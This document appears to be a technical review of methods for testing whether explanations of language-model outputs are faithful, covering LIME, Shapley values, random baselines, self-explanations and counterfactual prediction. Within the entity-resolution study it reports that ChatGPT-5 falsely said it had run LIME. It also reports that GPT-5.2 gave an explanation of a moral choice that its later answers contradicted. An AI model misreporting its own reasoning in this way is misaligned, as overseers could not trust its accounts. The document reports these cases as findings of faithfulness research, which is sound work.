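A prompt with 200 words has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible masks, and testing each one requires a run of a large model. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that sampled Shapley values for text classifiers become stable only with more than 2,000 samples, and that longer texts need more.

Grouping words reduces computation more. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of combining 200 tokens into eight meaningful segments. Naudot and colleagues instead keep single features and compute Shapley values only within a short window that slides along the text, leaving everything outside the window in place. This misses interactions between distant words, and the attributions may no longer add up to the total.

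| Approach | Features | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 200 | about 10<sup>60</sup> |
| Sliding window of five features, with stored results | 200 | 3,152 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 200 | 201 |
| Exact Shapley values after grouping | 8 | 256 |
| One ContextCite explanation | 98 | 32 |

ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are features because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In the 98-sentence example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well. An answer that drew on dozens of sentences would need more runs.

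### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model is given an article about France and answers that the capital is Paris. Deleting the sentence that names Paris will probably not change the answer. This doesn't show whether the model originally used the sentence, because it could have learned the answer in training. Redundant features cause the same problem in any model, but here the redundant information is stored in the model's weights, so masking the input cannot remove it.

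Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such problems make current tests unsuitable for self-explanations, the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. Their opinion paper takes three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind tests of faithfulness and objects to each:

- **Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.** But one language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt.
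- **A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.** But removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.** But a model may ignore the input and rely on its training. Some models still predict a sentiment when every word that expresses one is missing.

They add that an altered prompt can make a model refuse to answer, and that artificial text may contain patterns it can exploit.

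The first two objections are reasons to use better controls, such as repeated runs and random deletions, which show how much the answer changes anyway. The third is more serious, but Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation. If a model's explanation lists the word "superb" as necessary for calling a review positive, but the model gives the same answer without it, the explanation is wrong.

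Their argument applies less directly to LIME and SHAP, whose attributions describe how the score changes when features are removed. If removing a sentence leaves the score unchanged, a low attribution for that sentence is correct, even though it does not show whether the model got the answer from the input or from its training.

### LIME with fluent rewrites

Deleting "the" and "was" from "The movie was bad" leaves "movie bad", which a classifier may handle differently from ordinary English. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, replace deletion with rewriting:

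1. Choose 20 masks, favouring masks that remove words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words.
2. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write one sentence for each mask. It must copy the kept words exactly and fill the gaps with new ones.
3. For half the masks, ask for words that preserve the predicted label. For the other half, ask for words that push the prediction towards a different label, and forbid synonyms of important removed words.
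4. Run the explained classifier on the new sentences.
5. Fit a weighted linear surrogate, giving more weight to sentences that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

LIME-LLM was tested on BERT, an older and smaller language model, trained as a classifier for three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), toxic language (HateXplain) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). The test used 50 correctly classified texts from each dataset and compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important. The score in the table is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random attributions would score 0.5.

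| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP, which groups neighbouring words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe, which paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM improved on LIME by 34%, 87% and 135%, but LIME did much worse than chance in the comparisons that produced the two larger gains. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low CoLA score to broken sentences that provide no signal, but no signal would give a score of about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would have given 0.745, which is better than LIME-LLM's score. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic effect, perhaps from how the study handled negative weights or which class LIME explained.

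The study measures agreement with human highlights and calls this "fidelity". Such agreement is a test of plausibility, so the results don't show that LIME-LLM's explanations are more faithful.

Rewriting a text can also add the effect of the new words to the attribution. Suppose a classifier gives "a terrible film" a 0.9 probability of being negative, "a film" 0.5 and "a wonderful film" 0.1. Deleting "terrible" lowers the score by 0.4, while replacing it with "wonderful" lowers it by 0.8. Half of the second drop comes from the new word, but the mask records only that "terrible" is gone, so the surrogate attributes the whole drop to its removal. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" might not change the score at all. The attribution therefore depends on how many rewrites are meant to produce each label.

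These rewrites resemble conditional removal, except that LIME-LLM prompts for words that favour a chosen label instead of averaging over the words that usually occur in that context. It also chooses masks using prior ideas about which words matter, so its explanations could look sensible even when the classifier uses an odd shortcut.

Changing the rewriting model can noticeably change the results. With the same classifier, the SST-2 score was 0.681 with Claude, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Rewriting adds a moderate amount of time for short texts, because one call produces all 20 rewrites. With Claude, 150 explanations took 58 minutes.

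### Random baselines and two kinds of removal

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test whether the words an explanation selects work better than randomly chosen words. They keep the top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the original score survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}.$$

If the full text scores 0.78, the selected words 0.72 and an empty input 0.50, the selection preserves 79% of the signal. They then repeat the test with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these that the explanation beats, and the *p*-value is

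$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random selections that do at least as well}}{50+1}.$$

An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 has a win rate of 92%, but its *p*-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. For a *p*-value below 0.05, it must beat at least 49.

ICE either deletes the other tokens or replaces them with text from other examples, avoiding words that reveal the label. Basu and Chakraborty tested attributions from attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks. The table gives some win rates for attention. In e-SNLI, the model must judge how two sentences are logically related, and IMDB contains long film reviews.

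| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement with other text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, SST-2 | 68.4% | 59.6% |

The gap of 44 percentage points for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI is large enough to reverse the test's conclusion. For gradients on the same model and task, the two win rates were 83.7% and 83.4%, so which attribution looks better also depends on the removal method. This case is extreme, since the median gap across the 21 comparisons on shorter texts was 1.7 points. On the long reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review damages it more than replacing the same amount.

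Removing text by deletion leaves fragments, while replacing it can introduce evidence for another answer. When both methods give a high win rate, as they do for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the result is less likely to depend on either artefact.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution had win rates below 50% with deletion, which they call "anti-faithful". Half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, and ties count as losses, so many may be no worse than random. Some individual failures are clear, such as when Llama 3.1's gradients selected the word "a" for a film described as "gorgeous, witty, seductive" and lost to every random selection.

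ICE tested LIME and three other methods on BERT. On SST-2, LIME had the best average sufficiency, but it significantly beat random words for only 11.4% of the sentences, and the other three never did. Significance is hard to reach on short sentences because a ten-word sentence contains only 45 pairs of words, so random draws will often include the best pair. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradients significantly beat random words 57.4% of the time, and LIME never did.

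On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between win rates and agreement with human highlights, with an absolute value below 0.04 for all three models they checked. This is another reason not to treat LIME-LLM's agreement with people as evidence of faithfulness.

### Models that score their own inputs

A language model can also produce an attribution when asked for one. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared these self-explanations with attributions computed from altered inputs. The task was to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The researchers tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, including three new ones that the models could not have seen in training.

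They asked each model for a decision and a score for every field or word, using three prompt styles. For comparison, they ran LEMON, a version of LIME for pairs of records, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the decision changes. They then removed between 10% and 90% of the features, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a lower area being better.

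| Explanation | Area, whole fields | Area, single words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanations | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| LEMON and CERTA | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

The difference was statistically significant in every comparison between a self-explanation and one of the other methods. Self-explanations also varied with the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between explanations from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5.

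LEMON and CERTA had an advantage because they choose important features by changing the input, which is also how the test scores them. The prompts for self-explanations did not tell the models to base their scores on removal. F1 also depends on the true labels, so if removing features corrects a model's mistake, this lowers the explanation's score even though it shows that those features mattered. The study also did not score a random ranking for comparison. The results are good evidence that self-explanations are worse than LEMON and CERTA at finding the features whose removal damages performance, but they don't show that self-explanations contain no useful information.

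Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. None of the models had run LIME, but ChatGPT-5 most often said that it had and gave the kernel formula, though some of its responses described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the algorithm. Llama gave different methods for different records.

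The better explanations take far more computation because each altered pair of records requires another call to the model. Ellmer is a compromise. It first collects self-explanations from the three prompts and keeps the features they name most often, then runs LEMON or CERTA on only those features. With CERTA, faithfulness was nearly the same as with the full method, differing by 0.01 on average. Ellmer's variants used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full methods. Self-explanations can therefore help choose which features to test, even when their own scores are unreliable.

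### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid deletion by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other realistic questions. For example, a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the record of another patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

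$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 6/20, or 30%. The explanation has removed 30% of the predictor's errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. NSG, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% to 37%. For the ten models they list, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

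A plausible explanation might help the predictor even if it reveals nothing specific about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%, so most of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. Self-explanations had a small advantage in all five model families, which is some evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that language models lack access to the processes behind their answers.

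Mayne and colleagues point out that the test resembles LIME's search for a surrogate that matches the model near one input. The predictor and the explanation together act as the surrogate, and the patients who differ in at most two features are the neighbourhood. LIME's loss measures errors in a numerical score on artificially altered inputs, while NSG counts wrong predictions about real cases and subtracts what the predictor could already guess without the explanation.

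This helps reconcile the result with the entity-resolution study, because a stated explanation can improve predictions about similar patients and still rank words less accurately than LEMON does. Mayne and colleagues did not give their predictors LIME or SHAP attributions, so the two studies do not show which kind of explanation is more useful for predicting a model's next answer.
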